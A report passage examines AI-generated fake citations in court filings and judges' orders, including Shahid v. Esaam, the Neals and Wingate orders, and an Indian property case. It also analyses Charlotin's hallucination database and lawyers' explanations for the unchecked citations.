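That appears to have happened in a Georgia divorce. Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband, Sufyan Esaam, had given notice of it by publication without trying hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. On appeal, Watkins (2025) observed in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have written the order. Lynch had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request. None of the seven cases cited in that response seems to exist, so the judge could have discovered the problem by looking up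 any one of them.

Shahid's side pointed out the two false cases on appeal. The opinion does not say whether her lawyers had looked up the seven cases before the trial judge ruled. Lynch did not respond to the point in her appeal brief. Of the brief's 15 citations, seven were to non-existent cases and four were to real cases unrelated to the argument. Lynch used one of the invented cases to ask for legal fees that Georgia law does not allow.

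The appeal also shows how much protection a signed order normally has. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeal courts presume that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption only because the invented cases were visible in the order itself. She would have had a harder argument if the order had misrepresented two real cases. The appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most it could.

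*Shahid* is better evidence of how well judges check citations than of AI use. The court made no finding on who or what had put the invented cases into the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had written the appeal brief. In a footnote, it noted that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus. It called this consistent with research in which general chatbots gave false answers to at least 75% of questions about a court's core ruling. Those percentages measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence that AI wrote the brief, and the invented cases are a much stronger reason to suspect it.

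Eleven days later, another Georgia court, the Fulton County Superior Court, issued its *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025). It applies to everyone who files in Judge Schwall's division and covers proposed orders as well as briefs.

### The special master who was nearly persuaded

Michael Wilner, the special master in *Lacey*, almost put false authorities into one of his own orders. In the C.D. Cal. file, he says he read the plaintiff's brief and "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities that they cited". He looked them up to learn more and found they did not exist. Wilner called this scary and said it had almost led to "the scarier outcome" of using the false material in a ruling.

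He had not set out to check the brief. One of the decisions he opened was *National Steel Products*, which the brief quoted at length in strong support of Lacey's position. Judges who look up authorities out of interest will tend to open those that matter most to the dispute. They could easily miss a false citation for a routine rule they already accept.

Both parties submitted their briefs at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers could not point out the false cases to Wilner in a reply. Lacey's lawyers argued that this timing meant they had not harmed State Farm. Wilner gave the argument no weight. The timing makes the episode more worrying, because Wilner was the only person outside Lacey's team who could have caught the errors before he ruled.

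*Lacey* also puts a rare price on the work that false citations cause, because special masters bill for their time and ordinary judges doing the same work do not. Wilner's $26,100 in fees covered reading the versions of a ten-page brief, issuing orders, reviewing the responses, holding a hearing and writing the sanctions decision.

Other judges have described the burden as lost time. Aycock wrote that her court was dealing with AI hallucinations "yet again", after sanctioning lawyers in two other cases in December 2025. In *Withers*, she could not decide the city's motion for judgment because of the false citations, and she cancelled a trial set for March 2026. Watkins repeated a passage from *Mata* about how fake opinions take the court's time from other work.

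Most of this time is spent after someone finds the first false case. Wilner reported the first two problems within hours, but the investigation and penalties took another three weeks. The time involved is therefore a poor reason for a judge not to look up a citation, though judges have better grounds to object to doing the lawyers' work, since even quick lookups add up when a court receives many briefs with dozens of citations each.

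### Errors from two federal judges' own chambers

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued orders containing AI errors that had not come from any lawyer. Senator Chuck Grassley, then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October to ask what had happened. Neals (2025), of New Jersey, and Wingate (2025), of Mississippi, replied in letters that the courts' administrative office forwarded to him.

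| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Refusal to dismiss investors' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, 30 June 2025 | Temporary block on a state law restricting diversity programmes in education, 20 July 2025 |
| Use of AI | A law school intern did legal research with ChatGPT | A law clerk used Perplexity as a drafting aid to pull together public information from the docket |
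| Step skipped | The chambers' several levels of review, including cite-checking | The chambers' several levels of review, including cite-checking |
| Who reported the errors | Defence lawyers, 22 days later | The state's lawyers, two days later |
| Change afterwards | A written ban on generative AI in research and drafting, and a stronger review process | Review by a second law clerk, and a printed copy of every cited case with the final draft |

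The errors in the two orders differed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Neals's opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants and to earlier decisions. It also stated that courts had refused to dismiss certain lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed. Those mistakes made the cited cases appear to support the ruling more than they did.

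Wingate's order misstated basic facts of the case. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who were not parties and wrongly presented phrases such as "critical race theory" as quotations from the state law. The order also cited statements from four people who do not appear in the court record. The clerk could have caught some of these errors without legal research by comparing the names with those in the lawsuit.

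Both judges said in their letters that an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake. If so, the errors got through because nobody carried out the usual review. But this explanation comes from the people responsible, and the letters are not fully independent accounts. They are dated one day apart and describe the review process and the mistake in almost the same words. Each contains the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The judges may have had the same help in writing them, or one may have worked from the other's draft.

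Neals had already banned generative AI in research and drafting, but only orally. He said the intern had broken that rule and the law school's own policy. A written ban is clearer, but it would not by itself expose an intern who ignored it, so the review before publication matters more. Both judges also noted that their cite-checking software contains AI and that clerks are supposed to check its output.

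Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals withdrew his opinion the day after CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him, and that he again refused to dismiss the lawsuit in late August. The false quotations and misreported outcomes had therefore not changed his decision.

### The corrected order still cited an invented case

Wingate's explanation is harder to accept because his corrected order still contained errors. On 23 July 2025 the court replaced the faulty order with a version that still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent case attributed to the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the news outlet Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month.

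In his letter to the administrative office three months later, Wingate blamed the posting of an unreviewed draft and did not mention *Cousins*. Either nobody properly reviewed the replacement, or the review missed a case that a search would have failed to find. His new rule that every cited case be printed would have exposed it, but printing cases does not prevent misrepresentation unless the second clerk also reads them.

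The case came before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. Arrington reports that the judges brought up at oral argument that *Cousins* did not exist. On 22 October 2026 they cancelled a later order by Wingate against the state law and told his court to give the case to another judge. The opinion referred to "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", which Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* also quoted. The panel also criticised Wingate's reading of Supreme Court decisions, so the AI errors were not its only reason for acting.

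Robinson notes that one of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which gave the result. The stronger language therefore came from the other two judges. The court did not decide whether the state law was constitutional and did not sanction Wingate. It relied on his earlier statements for its account of how AI came to be used in the drafting.

### The invented judgments in an Indian property case

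A junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, also signed an August 2025 order that cited four nonexistent judgments, according to the legal blog Law and Other Things. The order concerned a report by an advocate commissioner, a lawyer the court appoints to gather evidence. The losing side challenged the citations. The judge then told the High Court about using an AI tool for the first time in drafting the order, ApniLaw reports.

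The High Court let the order stand in January 2026. Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* explains that the trial judge had applied settled rules on the weight of a commissioner's report. The report was only one piece of evidence, and the parties could still contest it at trial. But the High Court told judges to verify every authority themselves.

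India's Supreme Court took a harder line in its order of 27 February 2026 in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). It said that relying on fake AI-generated judgments would be "a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow", according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct*. The judges asked for the views of the government's chief lawyers and the national body that regulates advocates. They also stopped the trial court from proceeding on the commissioner's report in the meantime, according to Verdictum (2026). A month later, in another case, the same court said that the circulation of non-existent AI judgments had reached epidemic proportions worldwide.

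A correct result does not show that the judge checked the law. Still, the High Court had a reasonable point. If the legal rule is settled, cancelling the order delays the case and may lead to the same decision, as it did in New Jersey. Williams had similarly argued in *Withers* that her legal propositions were right even though the cases were invented. Aycock answered by quoting an Alabama federal court, which had called such a coincidence "a stroke of pure luck". The Alabama court worried that leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip the check. The same concern applies to judges, who can feel just as sure.

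### Why a judge's error may stay hidden

A lawyer who files a false citation faces an opponent who wants to discredit the filing and a judge who can demand an explanation under oath. When the error is in a ruling, the winning side has little reason to report it. The losing side has a strong reason to, but needs the time and money to study the ruling and perhaps to appeal. Grassley raised this problem in a Senate speech, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Both faulty federal orders came in cases with well-resourced parties, and he feared that the errors might never have been found if the party affected had been poor or had no lawyer.

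Judges also control the record of their own mistakes. Neals and Wingate both removed the original orders from the public docket. Each told Grassley that he did not want anyone to rely on a flawed order. That is a fair reason to mark an order as withdrawn but a weaker one to hide it. Wingate's court refused the state's request to restore the original and called the errors "clerical". The Fifth Circuit said it was "lucky" to have a copy, which was available only because the state had attached one to a later motion.

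It is also hard to make a judge explain. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, said in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* that nobody could compel the two judges to say what had happened and that they would probably face no discipline for staying silent. They later responded, but only after Senator Grassley asked. CorMedix's lawyers had not mentioned AI in their letter to Neals, so a reader of the court file would have seen a list of mistakes with no stated cause.

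However, the losing parties found errors in all four rulings: Shahid's side in Georgia, the defendants in New Jersey and Vijayawada, and the state in Mississippi. The losing side probably reads a ruling more carefully than anyone else does. Some of their checks were good. CorMedix's lawyers, for example, noticed that the opinion had misreported the outcomes of real cases.

As with lawyers' filings, though, nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed. The Mississippi case suggests that even a motivated reader may miss some. The Senate committee's summary of the state's complaint lists wrong parties, misquoted law, unsupported facts and unknown witnesses. The state's lawyers could have recognised all of these from their own knowledge of the case. The summary does not list *Cousins*, which stayed in the corrected order for 15 months.

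There is no official count of such rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave Grassley no figure for faulty orders and said it did not systematically track even the cases in which judges had acted on suspected AI use in other people's filings.

### Guidance for judges, and the call for firmer rules

Judges had some advice before these errors occurred. In February 2025, five judges and a professor of law and computer science published *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines for judges and their staff (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). The federal judiciary issued its interim guidance on 31 July, eleven days after Wingate's order.

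According to the Administrative Office, the interim guidance is that judges and staff should not delegate decisions to AI and should take extreme care when using it on new legal questions. They remain accountable for the work, and should independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose their use of it. The office described these as general suggestions that apply while it works on permanent policies, and it encouraged individual courts to decide which tasks approved tools may perform.

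The two federal judges said that their chambers already checked every draft before publication. More advice to verify everything, though sound, would not have stopped a draft that skipped the check. It might be more useful to bar staff from posting an order until a named person confirms that someone has opened each cited case. Wingate's requirement to attach printed cases comes close to this, because a missing printout is easy to see.

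The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes Grassley asking for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent AI policies and guidelines". In his Senate speech, also in October 2025, he called on every federal judge to adopt measures against misuse and said Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem. As an example, he praised Judge Cronan of New York, who had begun requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had personally reviewed each filing for accuracy. As Grassley described it, this requirement applies to the lawyers who file papers, but the errors that had prompted his speech came from judges' own staff.

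## What the databases of court decisions count

The administrators of the US federal courts do not systematically track false citations, so most published figures come from a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on AI errors in court. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 2026. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin said.

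Other people have used the same list to argue that the problem is out of control. To judge between the two views, a reader needs to know what an entry represents and how many errors the list leaves out.

### What gets a decision onto the list

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but the court does not need proof of AI use. A decision like *Shahid* qualifies, since the judges were sure that the cited cases did not exist, even though they could only speculate about AI.

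Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he calls a judgment call. He listed *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas decision of January 2026, although the court did not establish whether the brief contained any hallucinations. He noted that his own citation-checking software had found at least two. For an entry from Manchester in 2023, he relied on a report in the Law Society Gazette and was not sure that a formal decision existed.

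For each decision he records the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the kinds of error, the outcome and any financial penalty. Each decision counts once, whether it involves many invented cases, as in *Mata*, or a single wrong citation.

An entry does not have to involve a lawyer or a punishment. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, made a common mistake in describing the list as cases in which a lawyer "was caught in the act and (usually) disciplined for it". The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found that only 587 of the 1,492 US entries involved a lawyer. Charlotin had marked 116 of those 587 as leading to a professional sanction. Of the 50 decisions Charlotin listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 recorded a warning.

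### Totals by year, country and type of party

*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts the US entries by year as of late July. In October, Vaquill AI counted the US entries involving a lawyer, also by year.

| Year of decision | All US entries, 27 July 2026 | US entries involving a lawyer, 12 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
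| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

People without lawyers account for most of the total. Vaquill AI counted 885 US entries (59%) for pro se litigants and 587 (39%) for lawyers. The remaining 20 or so involve experts, judges, prosecutors and others. Langham nevertheless introduces the figures as falsehoods "submitted under an attorney's signature", which describes the smaller group. A pro se litigant who cites an invented case may have no legal training and no access to Westlaw, so the 587 entries for lawyers are the relevant US count for how trained professionals check AI output.

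Most of the steep rise in 2025 is probably real, though some of it could come from better searching, because Charlotin began in April of that year and had to look for earlier decisions afterwards. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that if better searching explained the rise, it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024, but it has turned up few. This isn't conclusive, since judges in 2023 may have come across invented cases without suspecting AI or mentioning it.

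About two-thirds of all entries come from the United States. In June 2026, when the list had 1,600 entries from 35 countries, AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gave 1,116 for the United States, 173 for Canada, 74 for Australia and 59 for Britain. Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools, and he told Robert that his US coverage is strong because court information is easier to get there, so the counts can't be used to rank countries by carelessness.

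The British figure also depends on which cases are included. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list that includes suspected and disputed cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these percentages describe his collection and do not show which group makes more errors.

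For American decisions, the two big legal publishers provide a partial cross-check. Both began labelling opinions that discuss fake citations after an embarrassment in 2023. Castel had attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata* as an exhibit, and Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its text with links to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared the three collections in early June:

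| | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are fairly close, so Charlotin is probably not inflating the number of federal decisions. The state counts differ by more than a factor of two, and many state decisions may be missing from all three collections. The collections are also not fully independent. For one Tennessee decision, Charlotin quotes an editor's note that warns of invalid citations and closely resembles the publishers' labels.

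### A growing total and a level flow

In May 2026 Charlotin said that new cases had reached "a plateau of around 350, 400 decisions a quarter", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe steady growth, and Demir wrote in October that "the cases keep growing". These statements are compatible, because the total grows steadily if 400 decisions are added every quarter.

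Confusing the two is easy. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" and then cited Charlotin's count of 239 cases involving American lawyers. The court may have been right about the trend in February, but a running total cannot fall, so 239 is no evidence for it. The rate at which the total rises is more informative:

| Date | Entries | Added per day since the previous row |
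|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

From December to October, Charlotin added about five decisions a day, and the pace did not increase. That is roughly 455 a quarter, more than the 350 to 400 he mentioned, because he was also adding older decisions he had just found.

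Many decisions were added to the list late. Demir found 2,203 entries in October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year, leaving 939 from 2025 or earlier. On 16 December 2025 the list had only 690 entries, 249 fewer. At 400 decisions a quarter, courts would have issued about 65 of those 249 in the rest of December. The other 184 or so must already have existed on 16 December, so the total published then was about a fifth too low.

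The October figure fits a plateau well. At 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, the total for 2026 would have been roughly 1,100 to 1,250 by mid-October. Demir's count of 1,264 is just above that range, and late additions easily account for the difference.

The newest figures appear to show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, though Demir cites a test in which newer ChatGPT models did not consistently produce fewer false citations. The counts cannot show how much of the decline is due to better tools, more careful lawyers or fear of penalties.

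It is too early to be sure that the count fell between the first and third quarters. Charlotin estimated 350 to 400 cases for the first quarter about seven weeks after it ended, and that quarter's count has since reached 462. Robert reported the third quarter's count of 376 nearly eight weeks after that quarter ended. If late additions raise it by a similar amount, it will end up about level with the first quarter's. Charlotin's range was a rough spoken estimate, so this comparison is approximate, but it is reason enough not to compare an old quarter's count with a recent one's.

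The last row of the table is better evidence of a slowdown, because it includes decisions of any age. Additions dropped from 5 a day to 3.4. But that covers only six weeks, and the pace depends on how much time Charlotin and his contributors spend looking. He credits one contributor with nine of the 50 decisions from mid-January.

New entries for American lawyers had not clearly slowed by October. Langham counted 256 for 2026 by 27 July, or about 112 a quarter. Vaquill AI counted 361 in October, which implies that Charlotin added about 125 a quarter after 27 July, including decisions found late.

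Errors also appear in the counts only after a delay. Robert describes the quarterly figures as court filings, but Charlotin dates each entry by the court's decision. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers filed their false citations between January and May 2025, and the judge ruled on sanctions that December. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware decision about a brief from the previous year. If lawyers became more careful in the summer of 2026, much of the effect would not appear until 2027.

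### Small firms, plaintiffs and ChatGPT

Charlotin does not record the size of a lawyer's firm, so Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked it up for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025). She downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, which left 114 after she removed a duplicate and two pro se cases. She read the court orders to find out who had filed the faulty papers, then checked firm websites and directories. She had to guess that some lawyers worked alone, using clues such as the firm name "Law Office of Jane Smith".

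The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Lawyers working alone (65) and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (51) made up 90% of these. Only 11 firms were larger, and two of those, Ellis George and K&L Gates, were counted because of the same brief in *Lacey*. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days, so the cases are not all independent.

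The 90% figure does not by itself show that small firms check citations less carefully, because small firms are very common. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as one "dominated by small and solo practices". If small firms filed 90% of all briefs, they would account for 90% of the errors even if everyone checked equally well. Their real share of briefs is probably lower, since a firm of 1,000 lawyers files far more than a lawyer working alone, but she does not have the figure. Less careful checking is still a possible explanation, because small firms have fewer people to do it, and Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff.

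The choice of tool may matter as much as the checking. Schwartz used ChatGPT in *Mata* after his small firm's research service didn't give him the federal cases he needed. A general chatbot can invent whole cases, while a firm that pays for a retrieval-based tool is more likely to misrepresent real ones, as Howe did in *Farris*. Large firms could make as many errors per brief and still appear in the databases less often, because their errors are harder to catch. They may also have more money to correct a mistake or settle a case before a judge writes about it.

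Pfefferkorn attributed 64 of the 114 cases (56%) to the plaintiff's lawyers and 35 to the defendant's. The other 15 fit neither category. This comparison is fairer than the one by firm size, because almost every lawsuit has both a plaintiff and a defendant. It may still reflect firm size, because companies and insurers are often defendants and can afford larger firms, while many people who sue them hire small ones.

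Only 34 of the cases named an AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Westlaw's tools came next with six. In Vaquill AI's much larger count a year later, 117 of the 587 US entries involving a lawyer named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's share was about half in both counts, but this may be because lawyers use it most, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is the least reliable tool. Lawyers may also find it easier to admit to using a famous chatbot than to work out which of several products made the mistake. In *Lacey*, Copeland could not work out which product was responsible.

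### Errors that never become entries

An error reaches Charlotin's list only if the lawyers miss it, an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin or a contributor finds the decision. The UNC librarian who compared the collections found it "somewhat chilling" that they contain only errors that someone caught and a court reported.

Invented cases are easier to prove than misrepresented authorities, so they are much more likely to get through all these steps. Of Charlotin's 50 decisions from mid-January, 47 involved at least one fabricated case. The other three involved false quotations, and none was about misrepresented authority alone.

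Even so, Demir counted 933 entries, or 42%, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. People probably found many of these errors only because an invented case had made them suspicious, as happened in *Withers*.

This could make a falling count misleading. If better tools stop inventing cases, judges and opponents will lose the clue that most often leads them to check the rest of a filing. Entries could then decline while the number of misrepresented authorities stayed the same or rose. There are signs of this shift. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit as saying in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law.

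### The missing denominator

Clio, a legal software company, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023 in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), a rate of about one in 42,000. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) mentions the similar argument that such cases are a tiny share of the total, but adds that the danger of invented law comes from the cases that go undetected.

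The comparison is a poor measure of how well lawyers check citations. Many of those 40 million cases ended without anyone filing a brief that cites authorities, and most of the briefs that lawyers have filed since early 2023 may have involved no AI. The right comparison is with the number of AI-assisted filings that contain citations, which nobody knows.

Two made-up examples show how very different error rates can produce the same number of database entries. In the first, lawyers and litigants file 100,000 AI-assisted papers in a quarter, 4% contain a false citation, and one in ten of those errors is listed, which gives 400 entries. In the second, they file a million such papers, 0.08% contain a false citation, and half of those are listed, which also gives 400. The error rate is fifty times higher in the first example, but a reader couldn't tell from the database which example is closer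 to the truth.

Oliver Roberts has called for courts to report every AI-related sanction to the judiciary's administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). These reports would give a full count of sanctions without relying on volunteers, but they would leave out errors that nobody caught and would not show how many filings had no errors.

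*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, including papers that nobody had complained about. The audit found a sharp rise in nonexistent references after AI writing tools became widespread, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 for 2025 alone. Because it covered references that got past reviewers as well as those that reviewers rejected, it could also show that moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the nonexistent ones.

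A similar study of courts would take a random sample of filings, check every citation in them, and report lawyers and pro se litigants separately. It would need a comparison group from before 2022, because people made citation mistakes before chatbots existed. A sample of 10,000 filings would be enough to measure a 1% rate of filings with invented cases to within about 0.2 percentage points. Researchers could follow the same filings through the courts to see what share of the errors an opponent or judge noticed. Checking for misrepresented authorities would take much longer.

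An audit of filed briefs would measure how many errors reach the court but not how good lawyers are at catching them. A firm whose AI tool makes few mistakes could file clean briefs without checking anything, while a careful firm with a poor tool could remove 95 errors out of 100 and still file five. To distinguish these firms, researchers would need the AI's first draft as well as the final brief. Firms have little reason to hand over those drafts, which may contain confidential client information and evidence of carelessness.

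## What lawyers and judges say about their checking

Without the AI's first drafts, the main evidence of how an error got through is the lawyer's own explanation. In 2025, the technology news site 404 Media collected such explanations in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Its reporters started from Charlotin's list and obtained court records in which lawyers had formally explained or apologised. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers directly, but very few replied.

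The lawyers most often blamed an assistant. In at least seven of the 18 accounts, someone other than the lawyer who apologised had written the draft or supplied the citations. The lawyers also blamed illness, deaths in the family, computer failures and pressure to take on more work, and some gave several reasons.

### Lawyers who read the draft but not the cases

A Florida lawyer who was handling an appeal for free, and had little experience of appeals, paid a freelance paralegal to help write the brief. The lawyer then read, finalised and filed it. A Texas lawyer who still uses a dictation phone read a law clerk's draft but "did not thoroughly examine the cases cited therein". A New York lawyer reviewed a draft by a clerk who had researched it on Google, but did not check the citations. She said this was mainly because her husband had recently died. Her account appears to come from *Hall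 v. the Academy Charter School* (2025), in which the other side reported the fabricated authority and the judge ordered her to explain it.

All three read the draft without opening the cases, much as LoDuca had in *Mata*. The Florida and Texas lawyers also said they had not known their helpers were using AI. That is plausible, because a finished draft doesn't show how its author found a case. It is still a weak excuse, since paralegals and clerks also make mistakes without AI. The Texas lawyer has since banned staff from using AI and told them to provide a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked. The ban works only if staff obey it, but the printouts let him do the check he skipped.

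Other lawyers blamed their software. A lawyer in Washington, DC, took quotations and cases from a Lexis AI product, then edited the brief with the writing aids Grammarly and ProWritingAid. The lawyer claimed not to have noticed that quotations had appeared in the text, but admitted ignoring Lexis's warning to check the citations. A writing aid may have changed some wording, but checking the citations would have caught the errors whichever program had introduced them.

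A Louisiana lawyer said she had "mistakenly verified" her citations with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted product, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. She could not show the court her firm's research history because the colleague who had produced the citations was by then suspended from practice, so her account is poor evidence that Westlaw Precision invented any citations. The Washington lawyer had used the Lexis product since the previous summer without noticing a problem, and a record like that may be a more common reason for trusting a legal research tool too much.

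Some lawyers said they had not known that AI invents cases. A California lawyer who was fined $10,000 gave this reason for not checking quotations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* notes that lawyers could plausibly say this when the first false citations appeared. The explanation became harder to believe after two years of publicity. A lawyer may also know about the problem and still not check, as one of the next three cases shows.

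### Three lawyers who said they were short of time

Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for unchecked citations. The lawyers had very different deadlines.

| | *Kaur v. Desso* | *Dehghani v. Castro* | *Lexos v. Overstock* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | At most 5 days | 8 days | 24 days |
| Reason given | A respiratory infection and a client facing deportation | Other hearings | A dying mother and aunt |
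| Who or what supplied the errors | Claude | A freelance lawyer | ChatGPT |
| Penalty for the lawyer responsible | $1,000 and a course on AI | $1,500, a course and reports to two state bars | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the court and reports to state regulators |

The shortest deadline was in *Kaur v. Desso* (Nardacci, 2025). Dennis Desmarais represented a woman whom immigration officials had detained near the Canadian border and meant to deport to India. He had not practised in federal court for decades. Four days before his brief was due, he went to an urgent care clinic, and he said the infection kept him from working for three days. He used Claude for research and drafting and did not check the result, although he knew that AI tools produce fake citations and quotations.

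The brief contained at least four invented quotations, all attributed to real Supreme Court decisions. These decisions are free online, so Desmarais could have searched them for the quoted words in a few minutes.

Nardacci answered that Desmarais could have asked for a short extension. He had considered this but feared the court would disapprove, because his client had asked it to treat the case as an emergency. His fear was understandable, but Nardacci had already temporarily barred the government from moving the client out of the district, so a few days' delay would probably not have led to her deportation. The deadline also doesn't explain why he did nothing when the government pointed out false quotations two days after he filed. Nardacci found that he had acted in bad faith but set the fine below the usual range of $1,500 to $15,000, partly because of the emergency and his illness.

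In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the lawyer Felipe Millan paid a freelance lawyer $750 to write a brief because he had other hearings to attend. He left the emails to his paralegal, changed little except the formatting and read none of the cases cited. Six of them did not exist, and Millan later said the other thirteen did not support the statements they were cited for. The judge thought AI had probably invented the six, but nobody could confirm this because the freelancer said the research files no longer existed.

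Millan had bought work from the same company for five to seven years, and he told the court that he went through the briefs he bought for appeals. So he knew how to check bought work and decided that this brief did not need it. He said he had focused on the "gist" and could not imagine a licensed lawyer making up cases. His misplaced trust therefore mattered at least as much as his workload. The judge held that he had improperly delegated his duty and fined him twice the price of the brief. *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings* (Warren, 2025) reports that a later ruling upheld the sanctions despite Millan's argument that he had meant well.

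The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas describes the third case, a patent dispute, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, was spending much of his time in hospitals with his mother and aunt, who both died within four weeks of the filing. He asked ChatGPT twice for supporting cases. The second time, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order in his favour, because he thought this would produce the most relevant decisions. In Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), he swore that he had meant to check the results. He said he failed to do so "either because I thought I had already done so" or because of his scrambled state of mind.

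The judge expressed sympathy but replied that caring for dying relatives would certainly have justified an extension. Seth could also have asked a colleague to take over, even without saying why.

Seth's circumstances may explain why he did not check the cases, but four other lawyers who were not in his position also signed the brief without checking them. The lead lawyer never looked at the brief. Another was abroad on a family holiday. A junior associate added exhibit numbers and corrected typos, but nobody expected him to question a senior lawyer's research. The local counsel, David Cooper, received the brief on the day it was due and read all of it without opening any of the cases it cited.

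Cooper swore that none of the quotations or citations "drew my attention", so he did not check them. In an earlier brief he had noticed an incomplete citation, looked up the case and corrected it. He checked only what looked wrong, which works for typing errors but not for AI output, because an invented citation usually looks complete. He was not suspicious even of the invented *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, supposedly a case against the city where he has his office, decided by the court where he had appeared for 25 years. He now checks every citation himself or runs the brief through Westlaw's checking software.

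Lawyers still cite lack of time as a reason. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) quotes one who used Claude to draft a motion in May 2026 because of "tight time constraints". Haste probably does make lawyers more likely to skip checks. But Howe was not short of time in *Farris*, and an experiment that gives people different amounts of time is a better test of haste's effect than court statements.

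### How far to believe the explanations

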